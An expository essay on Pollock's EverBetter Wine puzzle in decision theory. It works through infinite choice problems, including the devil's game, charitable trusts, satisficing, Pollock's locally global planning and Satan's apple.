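# Pollock's ever better wine: a decision problem with no optimal act

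## The wine that improves forever, and why no drinking time is best

EverBetter Wine is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among possible acts given its beliefs and preferences. The philosopher John L. Pollock described it in "How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?", a paper in the September 1983 issue of the journal *Noûs*. A fine wine normally improves for some years and then goes bad. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, Pollock imagines a bottle that improves forever and asks when we should drink it. Whatever day the drinker picks, the wine would have been better on a later day. If she always waits for a better glass, she never drinks the wine. Since no day is best, she can't follow the ordinary advice to choose the best act.

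The puzzle depends on a few conditions. The drinker must be immortal, or at least have no last day, because someone certain to die on day 10,000 should drink then. There is only one bottle, so drinking it today rules out a better glass tomorrow. Waiting has no downside, such as storage fees or impatience. Never drinking must also be the worst outcome, since a collector who enjoyed owning the bottle forever at least as much as drinking it on any day could leave it unopened. Finally, the drinker picks her day once, at the start, and keeps to it; a drinker who reconsiders every morning faces further problems.

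### Expected utility and the optimal act

Decision theorists use a number, called utility, to represent how much an agent wants an outcome. Since most acts have uncertain outcomes, they score an act by its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an ordinary bottle of wine has a 3/4 chance of being sound, which the drinker values at 8, and a 1/4 chance of being corked, which she values at 0. Opening it has an expected utility of 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 0 = 6, so she should prefer it to a beer that is certain to be worth 5.

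Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, uses the name "expected value" for this quantity and writes it as

EV(A) = Σ U(O) · PROB(O/A),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O of the act A, U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and PROB(O/A) is its probability if the agent performs A. Classical decision theory, as he presents it, then requires the agent to choose an optimal act: one that no alternative beats in expected utility. He calls this the optimality prescription. Two acts may tie for the top, in which case both are optimal and the agent may take either. What the definition does not guarantee is that there is an optimal act in the first place.

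A finite list of options always has a best one, in the sense of an option that no other beats. Going through the list and keeping the better option at each comparison will find it. An infinite list has no last comparison, and it may or may not have a best option. An ordinary wine that peaks in its twentieth year has a best drinking day however long the calendar runs, but EverBetter Wine does not. For any day *n*, day *n* + 1 is also available and gives a better glass, so day *n* is not best. Never drinking is not best either, because drinking on any day is better. Pollock came to think this problem far more common than the wine example suggests. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock 2003) argues that an agent choosing among plans in the real world will usually find that none is optimal.

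### A bounded wine and an unbounded one

We haven't yet specified how much better the wine gets, and much depends on that. Let never drinking be worth 0 in every version.

In the first version, drinking on day *n* is worth *n*/(*n* + 1), so the values run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on. They get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so 1 is their least upper bound, the smallest number that no available utility exceeds. Day *n* falls short of 1 by exactly 1/(*n* + 1), which is at most 0.01 from day 99 onward and at most 0.001 from day 999 onward. However small a margin the drinker sets, all days after a certain point are near-optimal, meaning that they fall short of the bound by no more than that margin. She still has no optimal day, but from day 99 onward she can gain less than 0.01 by waiting, so satisficing, choosing an option because it is good enough, looks easy to justify.

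In the second version, drinking on day *n* is worth *n*. These utilities have no upper bound, so no day is close to the best possible, as a late enough day was in the first version. If the drinker opens the bottle on day 1,000, she gives up a wine twice as good on day 2,000. Whatever day she chooses, and however large an improvement we specify, some later day is better by at least that much.

The two scales represent different preferences about risk. Suppose the drinker must choose between the day-99 glass for certain and a gamble that yields some much later glass if she wins and no wine ever if she loses. On the bounded scale, the sure glass is worth 0.99 and every glass is worth less than 1, so she refuses any gamble with at least a 1 percent chance of losing, however late the prize. On the unbounded scale, the sure glass is worth 99 and an even chance of the day-199 glass is worth 99.5,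 so she takes the gamble. She would also take a one-in-a-million chance if the prize were late enough. Some theorists find such preferences implausible, and *Surreal Decisions* (2021) notes that orthodox decision theory assumes bounded utilities. That assumption rules out the unbounded scale but not the bounded one, whose values all lie between 0 and 1.

Both wines involve a discontinuity at infinity, which means that a series of ever better plans approaches a limit plan that is much worse than they are. The plans are "wait until day 1, then drink", "wait until day 2, then drink", and so on, each better than the one before. Every plan from the fifty-first onward includes waiting on day 50, and the same holds for any other day once the series has run far enough. The series therefore approaches the plan of waiting on every day, which is never drinking. In the bounded version, the utilities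 of the plans climb toward 1, while the utility of never drinking is 0.

Such a break can also occur within a finite lifetime. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives an example that takes an hour. At 12:00 a bank gives a man ten numbered roubles on condition that he burns the one with the lowest number. It repeats the offer at 12:30, at 12:45 and so on, making infinitely many offers before 1:00. Each offer leaves him nine roubles richer, but at 1:00 he has nothing, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and every other rouble at some later offer.

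### What a risk of death changes

Suppose now that the drinker is mortal and has a 99 percent chance of surviving each day. If she dies before the chosen day she never drinks, which is worth 0. For the bounded wine, the plan to drink on day *n* then has an expected utility of

0.99ⁿ × *n*/(*n* + 1).

Putting off the glass from day *n* to day *n* + 1 multiplies its value by (*n* + 1)²/(*n*(*n* + 2)) and her chance of living to drink it by 0.99. The delay pays if the product is greater than 1. Since *n*(*n* + 2) equals (*n* + 1)² − 1, this means (*n* + 1)² < 100, which holds up to day 8. At day 9 the two sides are equal, so days 9 and 10 tie with an expected utility of about 0.822, and every delay past day 10 lowers it. She can therefore follow the rule to choose an optimal act again, by drinking on either day.

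There is now a best day to drink because the chance of surviving to a very late day is close to zero. As the planned day gets later, the plan's expected utility approaches zero, which is also the utility of never drinking. Drinking on day 1 has an expected utility of 0.495. From day 70 onward, the chance of still being alive is below 0.495, and no glass is worth more than 1, so none of those days can match day 1. The best day must therefore be among the first 69, since a finite list always has a best member.

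Discounting has the same effect. If a drinker is certain to live but values a pleasure one day away at 99 percent of the same pleasure today, she multiplies the value of the day-*n* glass by the same 0.99ⁿ and gets the same two days. A fixed daily penalty for waiting also gives the bounded wine a best day. If each day in the cellar subtracts 0.001, the daily improvement is smaller than the penalty after day 31, so she should drink on that day.

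None of this works for every wine. If day *n* is worth *n*, the 1 percent daily risk of death still produces a best day, though a later one, with days 99 and 100 tied at an expected utility of about 36.6. But if the wine's value doubles daily, the expected utility of day *n* is 0.99ⁿ × 2ⁿ, or 1.98ⁿ, and each day of waiting nearly doubles it.

| Day chosen | Bounded wine, no risk of death | Bounded wine, 1% daily risk | Wine worth *n*, 1% daily risk | Wine worth 2ⁿ, 1% daily risk |
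|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.822 | 9.04 | 926 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.362 | 36.6 | about 4.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.00004 | 0.04 | about 4.6 × 10²⁹⁶ |

The drinker of the doubling wine will almost certainly be dead by day 1,000, but she should still prefer that day to day 100 because its expected utility is higher. The wine improves fast enough to outweigh the added risk of death. If the daily chance of death is a constant 1 percent, any wine that keeps improving by more than about 1.01 percent a day has no best day to drink it.

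Real drinkers die and real wine turns to vinegar, so one could avoid the puzzle by restricting decision theory to choices with finitely many options. Arntzenius and his co-authors consider this restriction, along with a requirement that utilities be bounded, but keep it only as a last resort because they regard such bans as ad hoc. Their objection seems fair, since the theory is supposed to explain what makes a choice rational, and a drinker who believed she was immortal would still have to choose when to drink.

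### The devil's offer and the charitable trust

Arntzenius and colleagues discuss the wine alongside two other puzzles of the same form. Edward J. Gracely published one of them in the journal *Analysis* in 1988. In Futility Closet's account, *The Devil's Game* (2012), a Ms. C arrives in hell and the devil offers her a single game of chance. If she wins she goes to heaven, and if she loses she stays in hell forever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 if she plays tomorrow, and so on, the same numbers as the values of the bounded wine. After a year her chance is about 0.997268, and one more day would add only about 0.000007. But the prize is infinite joy, and 0.000007 of an infinite good is still infinite, whereas another day in hell adds only finite torment. So it seems she should wait, and the same reasoning applies the next day. Gracely comments that it makes no sense to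 stay in a place forever in order to improve one's chances of leaving it.

Unlike waiting for the wine, waiting in hell is itself bad. If the stakes were finite, this would determine when Ms. C should play. For example, if winning were worth a million units more than losing and each day's delay lost her one unit, she should play on day 999. With an infinite prize, any increase in her chance of winning outweighs a day's delay, but expected utilities also become hard to compare. *Surreal Decisions* describes how maximizing expected utility gives counterintuitive advice in many situations when decision theorists add infinity to the scale of utilities. By the usual arithmetic, half of an infinite good is as large as 0.997268 of it, so all the days of play tie and Ms. C might as well play at once. The argument for delay instead compares the gain from one more day with the harm of waiting, without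 adding up the totals. That seems the better way to read the case, since a higher chance of heaven is surely worth having, but it departs from simply computing an expected utility for each day.

Maximizing expected utility does not commit Ms. C to waiting forever. *Deciding and time* (2014), a paper on Gracely's puzzle, grants that it seems to, but argues that the reasoning is invalid. If she makes a single choice among all the days, never playing is also an option, and playing on any day is better. Never playing therefore does not maximize expected utility, though no day of play does either. The same holds for never drinking the wine.

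Cliff Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) raises the problem without magic wine or a devil. It argues that altruists who want to do the most good face a dilemma when their options form an infinite series, each better than the last, so that none is best. Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) gives figures for a charitable fund facing this choice. An endowment of $100 million can treat a million people this year. If left alone for a year, it grows to $103 million and can treat 1,030,000. In a little less than fifty years it reaches $400 million, enough to treat four million people, and whoever runs the fund then will have the same reason to wait.

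Compound growth makes the trust improve like the doubling wine, only more slowly. If the trust has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, its expected good still rises by about 2 percent a year, so there is still no best date. Once the risk exceeds roughly 2.9 percent a year, delay becomes a loss and the trustees should spend everything at once. Discounting future benefits at a higher rate than the fund grows would have the same result, but Dorf on Law denies that suffering fifty years from now matters any less than suffering today. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* offers a more drastic remedy. In its example, money in trust doubles about every fifty years and does sixteen times as much good after two hundred, but someone who judges outcomes only by how they affect people now alive will see no good in that gift, because all of those people will be dead. For her, the dates stop getting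 better within a lifetime.

The number of people in need also limits how many a fund can help. But at 3 percent a year, the endowment in the example would take about three centuries to grow large enough to treat eight billion people, roughly the present population of the earth.

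## What to choose when every option is beaten by another

Suppose the drinker must name a day now and keep to it. The rule "choose an optimal act" gives her no reason to prefer a very good act to never drinking, the worst act, because neither is optimal.

### Ranking the days without a verdict

Arntzenius and colleagues discuss the same choice with years of life in place of wine. God offers to let someone live for any finite time she chooses, and she prefers a longer life to a shorter one. They hold that when no option is best, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. How much more we can say about her choice depends on whether her utility has an upper bound.

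If the value of a longer life has an upper limit, a vague guideline is to pick a very large number. Suppose a life of 100 years is worth 1/2 and each further century closes half of the remaining distance to 1. Then 200 years are worth 3/4, and 1,000 years are worth more than 0.999. The guideline does not settle whether to ask for 1,000 years or 10,000, but their values differ by less than 0.001.

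If each year adds the same amount of utility, the guideline fails, because a number is large only relative to an arbitrary threshold. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are conventions, like those of a temperature scale. If utility is bounded, the chooser can measure a shortfall as a share of the distance from the worst outcome to the bound, and changing the units does not affect that share. An unbounded utility has no such distance, and a change of units can turn a million into 1. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, one can then only rank the choices. Someone who asks for two years acts better than someone who asks for one, who acts better than someone who asks for none.

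One could object that this ranking is not yet advice. A person who asks for one year of life when she could have had a billion seems to have made a blunder, and a person who asks for a billion does not, yet the ranking only places each request below a better one. A defender of the ranking can answer that the objection depends on a line between rational and irrational requests, and that the case gives no basis for one. That seems right about how to judge a choice, but it leaves open how anyone makes one. Arntzenius and colleagues raise this question themselves and compare the chooser with Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and goes to one rather than starve. The comparison shows that an agent can choose without a decisive reason, but it doesn't cover the harder feature of the lifespan case, where the chooser always gives up something better.

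### Whether every choice is irrational

A harsher view is that the drinker faces a rational dilemma, in which every available act is irrational. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker describes a genie who grants any degree of well-being one names, and reports that Sorensen argued in 2006 that any choice in such cases is irrational because no option is optimal. Philosophers also cite chapter 5 of Michael Slote's *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) for the dilemma view, although Tucker lists the book among works that allow a rational choice.

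A short argument supports the dilemma. If only days 10 and 11 were on offer, naming day 10 would be irrational. Adding more days should not make day 10 any more sensible, since the better day 11 is still available. So naming day 10 is irrational on the full menu too, and the same reasoning applies to every other day. The second step relies on contraction consistency, the standard principle of choice theory that an option that is rational to choose from a large menu is also rational to choose from any smaller menu that contains it. Anyone who thinks the drinker may name some day must either give up this principle or allow her to name day 10 when day 11 is the only alternative.

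The view that the drinker faces a dilemma conflicts with the principle that a rational agent always has some permissible act. The drinker has consistent preferences and true beliefs, and she did nothing foolish to get into her position. In many everyday dilemmas the agent is to blame for her situation, as when she has made two promises that she cannot both keep. It is hard to see what the drinker has done wrong if nothing she could have done would have been right.

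Defenders of the dilemma can reply that she could have avoided any particular mistake. They may say that, for every number *n*, she ought to do better than day *n*. She can meet any finite number of these demands by naming a late enough day, but she cannot meet them all. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an agent must be able to meet all the demands of rationality at once or only each one individually.

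The second condition is more plausible if the demands are supposed to guide a choice. The dilemma view also needs the ranking of options that it was meant to improve on. Otherwise, opening the wine on day 1 is as wrong as opening it on day 1,000,000, and the drinker has no reason to prefer the later day. Even with a ranking, the view adds only a criticism of the drinker that would apply whatever she chose.

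### A good enough wine

The drinker might instead name a day on which the wine will be good enough. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, defends this kind of choice with examples. A man selling his house receives a firm bid at a price he considers good. He could wait several days for a higher bid without risking this one, but he accepts at once. A fairy-tale hero with a single wish asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life, although he knows he could ask for more and would benefit from it. Slote thinks neither man need be irrational, since each may simply have moderate desires.

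Philip Pettit objected that such a person has a reason to choose an option, because it is good enough, but no reason to choose it over a better one. Slote gives two answers. The first is that rational people often choose without a reason to prefer what they take, as anyone must when faced with two equally good staircases. The second is that a moderate person may have a reason to take less, because the larger amount is far more than she needs. The first answer is weak, because the staircases are equally good, while some wishes are better than others. The second is better, but it depends on what the person cares about.

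Slote distinguishes what would benefit a person from what she wants, and the moderate person in his example does not want the extra money. But utility depends on what a person wants, so if the drinker stops caring about improvements after day 1,000, every later day has the same utility for her as day 1,000, and she has an optimal act. Moderation of this kind does not solve the problem for a drinker who keeps wanting a better glass.

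Slote also remarks that people with unlimited wishes cannot help satisficing. They do not know exactly how much good each further sum of money would do them, so no particular sum is an optimizing wish. He allows a possible exception for someone who may wish for her own greatest well-being in those words. Even this exception fails for the wine, because "the best glass" does not refer to any glass.

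Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. A satisficing diner in a cafeteria line takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimizer continues to the end of the line, or until she judges that looking further is not worthwhile. To judge this, she must estimate her chance of finding something better, which the satisficer need not do. But the rule does not justify taking the worse of two known options. If a seller has offers of $200,000 and $210,000 and prefers the larger, he cannot defend taking the smaller by calling it satisfactory, because both are. Slote similarly concedes that a moderate seller need not turn down a firm offer of $90,000 for a firm offer of $80,000.

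Like the seller with two offers, the drinker already knows all her options and how they rank. But the seller can avoid refusing a free improvement by taking the larger offer, while the drinker has to refuse one whatever she does. If we object to her refusing any free improvement, we are therefore demanding the impossible. We could instead object only when she refuses a large improvement. She can avoid doing that with the bounded wine by naming a late enough day, but she can't avoid it with the unbounded wine. This weaker objection still applies to drinking the bounded wine on day 2, but it can't single out any day for the unbounded wine because it applies to all of them.

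This is also a reason to doubt contraction consistency. A drinker who must choose between days 10 and 11 can choose day 11, which has no better alternative. On the infinite menu every day has a better alternative, so it seems fair to judge her choice by a different standard. But this defends choosing day 10 only when the menu has no best day, and doesn't justify a general habit of turning down better options.

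### Picking a day, and where the threshold comes from

Schmidtz applies his theory to Pollock's wine. He suggests that a rational immortal might set herself a deadline of the end of the year and then pick New Year's Eve, the obvious day within that limit. She could not defend choosing New Year's Eve over the day after, but she could defend picking a day, because the only alternative was to stay undecided forever. So there was an optimal choice between picking and not picking, even though no day was optimal.

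This result depends on how the drinker groups her options. If "pick some day" and "never pick" are the only two, the first is best. But she could also divide the days into those before the end of the year and those after it, and then picking from the later group is better. If she divides them by century, every century is worse than the next, so again no option is best. Schmidtz could reply that he set out to defend only the act of picking, and he concedes that no particular day is defensible. This improves on calling every choice irrational, but it gives a drinker who names tomorrow the same defense as one who names a day a million years away.

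Tucker offers a way to defend the choice of day itself. He distinguishes reasons that require an act, which it is wrong to ignore without a competing consideration, from reasons that merely justify an act, which one may ignore freely. On the view he sketches, the fact that an option is better requires an agent to take it only if the alternative is not good enough. Otherwise, that fact merely justifies taking it. The drinker must then choose a day on which the wine is good enough, but may choose any such day. Critics of satisficing assume that a reason to choose the better option always requires choosing it. Tucker objects that they have not argued for this assumption, though he does not claim to have shown that it is false.

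However, most drinkers who choose a day are not satisficing by Tucker's own definitions. His satisficer aims at a certain level of the good for its own sake. Someone who wants as much as she can get, and settles for less only because there is no maximum, is doing what he calls motivated submaximization. So one can accept that the drinker may choose a suboptimal day and still think it irrational to take a lower offer when a higher one is available.

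Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, thinks that both of the usual satisficing rules have problems. A general permission to take whatever is good enough would let a shopper choose the worse ice cream at the same price, for no reason. A permission restricted to special circumstances, such as anxiety over a long house sale, is more plausible, but a maximizer can also explain that choice by counting the anxiety as a disadvantage. He instead bases satisficing on the vague ends that people pursue over long periods. For example, Mary wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. One more second of singing never makes a difference to her training, but if she always sings for one more second, she will never be ready. There is no greatest amount of singing that is compatible with running the marathon, so the only sensible aim is to do enough of both.

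In both Mary's problem and the wine case, "as much as possible" describes nothing the agent could aim at. In Mary's case this is because her ends are vague, whereas the drinker can state the exact value of drinking the wine on each day. The drinker could adopt a vague end, such as drinking a superb wine before too long, and then succeed by Tenenbaum's standard. But if she cares only about the quality of the wine, that preference doesn't determine what counts as "too long", so she would have to change what she wants.

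All of these defences need a threshold, and a non-arbitrary one is hard to find. As a working assumption, Tucker suggests that an option is good enough if the agent flourishes in it. That may work for the genie's offer of well-being, where a person could say what a flourishing life is like. Schmidtz observes that people's standards tend to rise with their expectations, which is a problem for an immortal who can expect any quality she likes. If she has to choose the threshold herself, she faces the original problem again, because she could always set a higher one and get a better wine without giving anything up. The threshold helps only if it comes from somewhere else, such as what she needs or the largest shortfall she is willing to accept, and the second is not available with the unbounded wine.

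### Pollock's plans without an optimum

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock later argued, without relying on immortality, that real-world plans usually have no optimum. In his example, an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Plan P1 is to deliver it to office 1, and plan P2, which takes more resources to carry out, is to deliver it to office 2. If P1 is worth 10, P2 is worth 8, and the unrelated task of recharging the battery, P3, is worth 5, then P2 + P3 is worth 13 and beats P1, with which it still competes. But P1 + P3 is worth 15 and beats P2 + P3, and the robot can extend either plan again with another useful errand. If it may adopt a plan only when no competing plan is better, it can almost never adopt one.

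Pollock defends P2 + P3 against the objection that it illegitimately joins two unrelated plans. In his example, a driver has a ton of gold and a ton of silver to move in a truck that can carry one ton, and loading both at once might damage the springs. The best course is to take the gold on one trip and the silver on another. This combines two separate plans, so a ban on such combinations would exclude it.

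Another way out is to compare only universal plans, which cover everything an agent will do for the rest of its existence and so leave no room for additions. Pollock objects that no real agent could construct one. An agent that notices only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations and would have to plan for each. Unlike the robot's errands, the wine would remain a problem even for an agent with unlimited computing power, because "wait until day *n*, then drink" can be part of a universal plan, and so no universal plan would be best.

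In place of optimizing, he proposes what he calls locally global planning. An agent's master plan is the combination of all the plans it has adopted and not yet carried out. It is rational to make a change C to a master plan M exactly when

EV(MΔC) > EV(M),

where MΔC is the master plan after the change. A change may add a plan, drop one, or do both, as when a driver finds a cheaper petrol station and replaces the old plan with a new one. The agent starts from a plan to do nothing and keeps improving on it. Pollock, in *Thinking about Acting*, describes the aim as finding good master plans and improving them as better ones come along. In the abstract of *Plans And Decisions* (2005), he calls decision-making a process that never terminates and has no precise target.

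Pollock denies that this is satisficing. A satisficer who has met her threshold stays content when a better plan turns up, whereas his agent switches to it. This causes trouble with the wine. Planning to drink on day 1 is better than having no plan, day 2 is better than day 1, and the rule makes every further replacement rational. If the drinker may take as long as she likes to name a day, the rule lets her go on improving her plan forever and never name one. If she may also revise the plan after the waiting has begun, the rule lets her put off the wine each evening and never drink it.

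Pollock holds that real agents have to act on the best plans they have found so far. Deadlines force them to stop planning, as when a robot's battery runs down or a sandstorm approaches a planetary rover. If the drinker has one minute to name a day, she should name the best she has thought of. But the rule doesn't settle how late a day she should reach. If she starts at day 1 and adds a day every second, she ends at day 61, and if she doubles the number every second, she ends beyond day 10¹⁸, though every change is an improvement either way. Without a deadline, she has no point at which to stop.

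In a review of *Thinking about Acting*, Morton still sees "something vaguely like satisficing" in the book, because the agent sticks with its overall plan of life as long as the results are good enough. He finds no justification for calculating so carefully over small plans and so loosely over the large one. He warns that a series of efficient steps may not add up to an efficient whole. The wine is an extreme case, since every replacement is an improvement but making all of them leaves the drinker with nothing.

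A rival proposal keeps optimization but applies it only to the salient options, those that stand out to the agent when she decides. If the drinker has in mind her hundredth birthday, the end of the century and the end of the millennium, she has a finite list and can choose the latest date on it. This proposal is attractive for ordinary decisions because it explains why people may ignore most of their options. But the drinker knows that the wine keeps improving, so she can hardly consider the last date on her list without noticing the day after. She may reply that she can know the dates continue without having each one in mind. Her choice then depends on which dates happened to occur to her, even though she knows in advance that there is a better one she hasn't thought of.

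### Leaving the day to chance

If no day deserves to be chosen, the drinker might prefer to draw one at random. But she cannot give every day the same chance, because any positive chance would add up to more than 1 over enough days, and a chance of zero would add up to zero over all of them. She therefore has to favour some days over others, so she must choose a lottery much as she had to choose a day.

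With the unbounded wine, one lottery looks especially promising. She tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss *k*, she drinks on day 2ᵏ. This has probability 1/2ᵏ and gives her a glass worth 2ᵏ, so each possible value of *k* contributes exactly 1 to the expected utility:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, while the utility of any fixed day is finite. The lottery therefore has a higher expected utility than any day she could name. It even qualifies as an optimal act, since no act can have an expected utility greater than infinity.

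But she could use the same coin tosses and drink one day later, on day 2ᵏ + 1. The delayed lottery dominates the original because it gives her a better glass however the coin lands. Yet the two tie on expected utility, which is infinite for both. Delaying another day improves on the second lottery, and so on without end.

The original lottery is also an odd substitute for naming a late day. Under it, she has a 511/512 chance of drinking by day 512, so naming day 1,000 would almost certainly get her a better wine. Whatever day she draws has finite utility, so if she goes by expected utility, she would rather give it up for a new draw.

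For the bounded wine, the lottery's expected utility is only about 0.764, because the early days lower the average. This is less than the utility of day 4, which is 0.8.

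## Deciding again every day: Satan's apple and endless waiting

If a drinker who has settled on day 1,000 can change her mind, she faces a further problem when that day comes, because the wine will be better tomorrow. Suppose, then, that she decides each day only whether to drink now or leave the bottle for tomorrow, instead of choosing once among all the days.

### Why no pattern of daily choices works

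The value of waiting today depends on what the drinker will do later. One approach is to treat her as a different player on each day, with the same preferences but control over that day only. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) applies this method to agents that discount future rewards. The solution it seeks is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy that all the players could agree on and that none of them would later have a reason to abandon. For the drinker, such a policy would specify for every day whether she would drink if the bottle were still full, and each day's choice would have to be the best one given the later choices.

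There is no such policy. Suppose there were one, and consider day 10 of the bounded wine, when the glass is worth 10/11. If she waits, on day 11 she will do whatever is best given her later choices, and since she could drink then, she will get at least 11/12. Waiting on day 10 is therefore better than drinking. The same reasoning applies to every other day, so she always waits and never drinks. But then her choice on day 11 gets her 0 when she could have had 11/12, so it was not the best choice, which contradicts the supposition. Tossing a coin each day does not help, because waiting is still strictly better every day, so any chance of drinking would lower her expected utility.

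If the calendar ended on day 30, she would wait until day 30 and drink then. With a longer calendar, she would wait until its last day. As the calendar grows, these solutions approach the policy of waiting every day, but that policy is not a solution when the calendar is endless. *Time Consistent Discounting* proves that an equilibrium exists for one class of infinite games by solving versions with no rewards after a certain date and taking a limit of their solutions. That last step fails for the wine because of the discontinuity at infinity. A 1 percent daily risk of death removes this discontinuity. The drinker of the bounded wine can then plan to wait until day 10 and to drink on any day from then on if the bottle is still full, and she will never have a reason to depart from this policy.

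When there is no such risk, it is not obvious which choice is wrong. Suppose she waits nine days, drinks on day 10, and would never have drunk after that. Then every choice she actually makes is the best one available. Waiting on the first nine days gets her the day-10 glass, and on day 10 the alternative is no wine at all. Her mistakes are all in choices she never has to make. If she reached day 11 with a full bottle and wasn't going to drink later, she ought to drink then, but she wouldn't. So she can have a good reason to open the bottle on day 10 only if she expects to choose badly from day 11 onward.

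Bacon (2020), in *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox*, describes a similar difficulty in which time has no first day. Each day a man may press a button that gives him a chocolate the first time anyone presses it and a painful zap every time after that. A display shows which he would get. It seems he should press when it reads "Chocolate" and refrain when it reads "Zap", but he cannot have done so every day. If he has never pressed, he has passed up a chocolate, and if he pressed for the first time on some day, he passed up a chocolate the day before. Bacon had earlier argued that a rational person could still be disposed to choose correctly on any given day, as long as she never faced the whole series. This defence does not carry over to the wine, because the drinker's correct choice depends on what she would do later rather than on a display she can read, so even her dispositions cannot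 all be correct.

### Two days in heaven for one in hell

Arntzenius and colleagues give a more painful example, "Trumped". Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him a deal. If he spends tomorrow in hell, he may spend the next two days in heaven before returning to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, as he is leaving hell, God offers him two more days in heaven if he first spends another day in hell. He accepts this deal and every later one, so he spends eternity in hell and never uses the days in heaven he has earned.

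If a day in heaven is worth 1, a day in hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0, stopping after *n* deals is worth 2*n* − *n* = *n*, the same as drinking the unbounded wine on day *n*. Arntzenius and colleagues say that Donald's mistake is to judge each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. Another day in hell earns him two days in heaven only if he eventually stops. They add that the story omits facts he would need, such as whether God will make another offer if he declines. If he knows that the offers will end when he refuses one and otherwise continue forever, he is in the drinker's position, and no pattern of choices is best at every step.

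Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that each of Donald's decisions was rational and only the sequence was irrational. They argue that a norm that applied only to whole sequences could not motivate anyone, since people face decisions one at a time. The individual decisions are also open to criticism. Donald accepted each deal because he expected to collect his reward later, and this expectation was false every time. If he had known that he would accept every later deal, he would have declined. The same is true of a drinker who waits forever. So neither case shows that an agent with true beliefs can be ruined by a series of rational choices.

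### Satan's apple

Arntzenius and colleagues designed another puzzle to show that. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She suffers no penalty unless she takes infinitely many, in which case God expels her from the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Satan advises her to consider the pieces one at a time. If she takes finitely many of the others, piece 1 gives her more apple without penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, God will expel her either way, and piece 1 still gives her more apple. Taking piece 1 therefore dominates refusing it. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and God expels her.

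Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns numerical values to the outcomes in the story. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2, the second is worth 1/4, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. If Eve takes the first *n* pieces and stops, she gets 1 − 1/2ⁿ. If she takes them all, she gets 1 − 10 = −9.

In the one-off version, Eve chooses all her pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her with someone choosing an outfit who has a pair of green pants that goes better than any other pair with every combination of shoes and shirt. If there are finitely many outfits, one of them is best, and it must include the green pants, because swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. This reasoning doesn't apply to Eve, because she has no best set of pieces. Any finite set would be better with one more piece, and every infinite set gets her expelled. Arntzenius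 and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require an agent to choose her dominant options. Eve should take some large finite number of pieces, and choosing that number is the same problem as choosing which day to name for the wine.

In the sequential version, Satan offers the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within a fixed time. What Eve should do depends on whether she can control her later choices. If she can bind herself at the start to take only the first million pieces, she faces the same problem as in the one-off version. If she cannot, but believes that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take every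 piece. Merely planning to stop after a million does not help, because when Satan offers the next piece, taking it is still better than refusing it.

To make this conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an endless row of advisors in separate cubicles. Each advisor decides about one piece and wants only what is best for Eve. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should take piece 37, and every other advisor should reason the same way. Eve loses the Garden although no advisor made a mistake. An evidential decision theorist, who treats an act as evidence about what else is true, may disagree. If advisor 37 thinks the others are like him, refusing his piece gives him more confidence that they will refuse theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reason because they are causal decision theorists, who count only what an act brings about. The disagreement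 disappears if the advisors' choices carry no information about one another, since both theories then favour taking the piece.

In the sequential version of Satan's apple, taking a piece is better whatever Eve does later, so she has a reason to take the next piece even if she foresees that she will take them all. Taking every piece is therefore best at every step, even though it leads to disaster. No pattern of choices about the wine is best at every step, because waiting is better only if the drinker will drink later. If she foresees that she never will, she has a reason to drink now.

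### Binding and small lapses

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an agent who cannot bind herself may suffer for it without being irrational. In a footnote, they credit Jamie Dreier with observing that the binding must be extremely secure. Suppose Eve resolves to refuse every further piece, but each time has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking it anyway. Over infinitely many offers, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

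The same weakness would help the wine drinker. Suppose she intends to wait every day but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of giving in. She will then drink eventually with probability 1. Waiting is also the best choice every day, because it leads to a later and better glass. For the bounded wine, this pattern has an expected utility of about 0.994. A smaller positive chance of giving in would always be better, so there is no best one, but a drinker with no chance of giving in gets nothing because she never opens the bottle.

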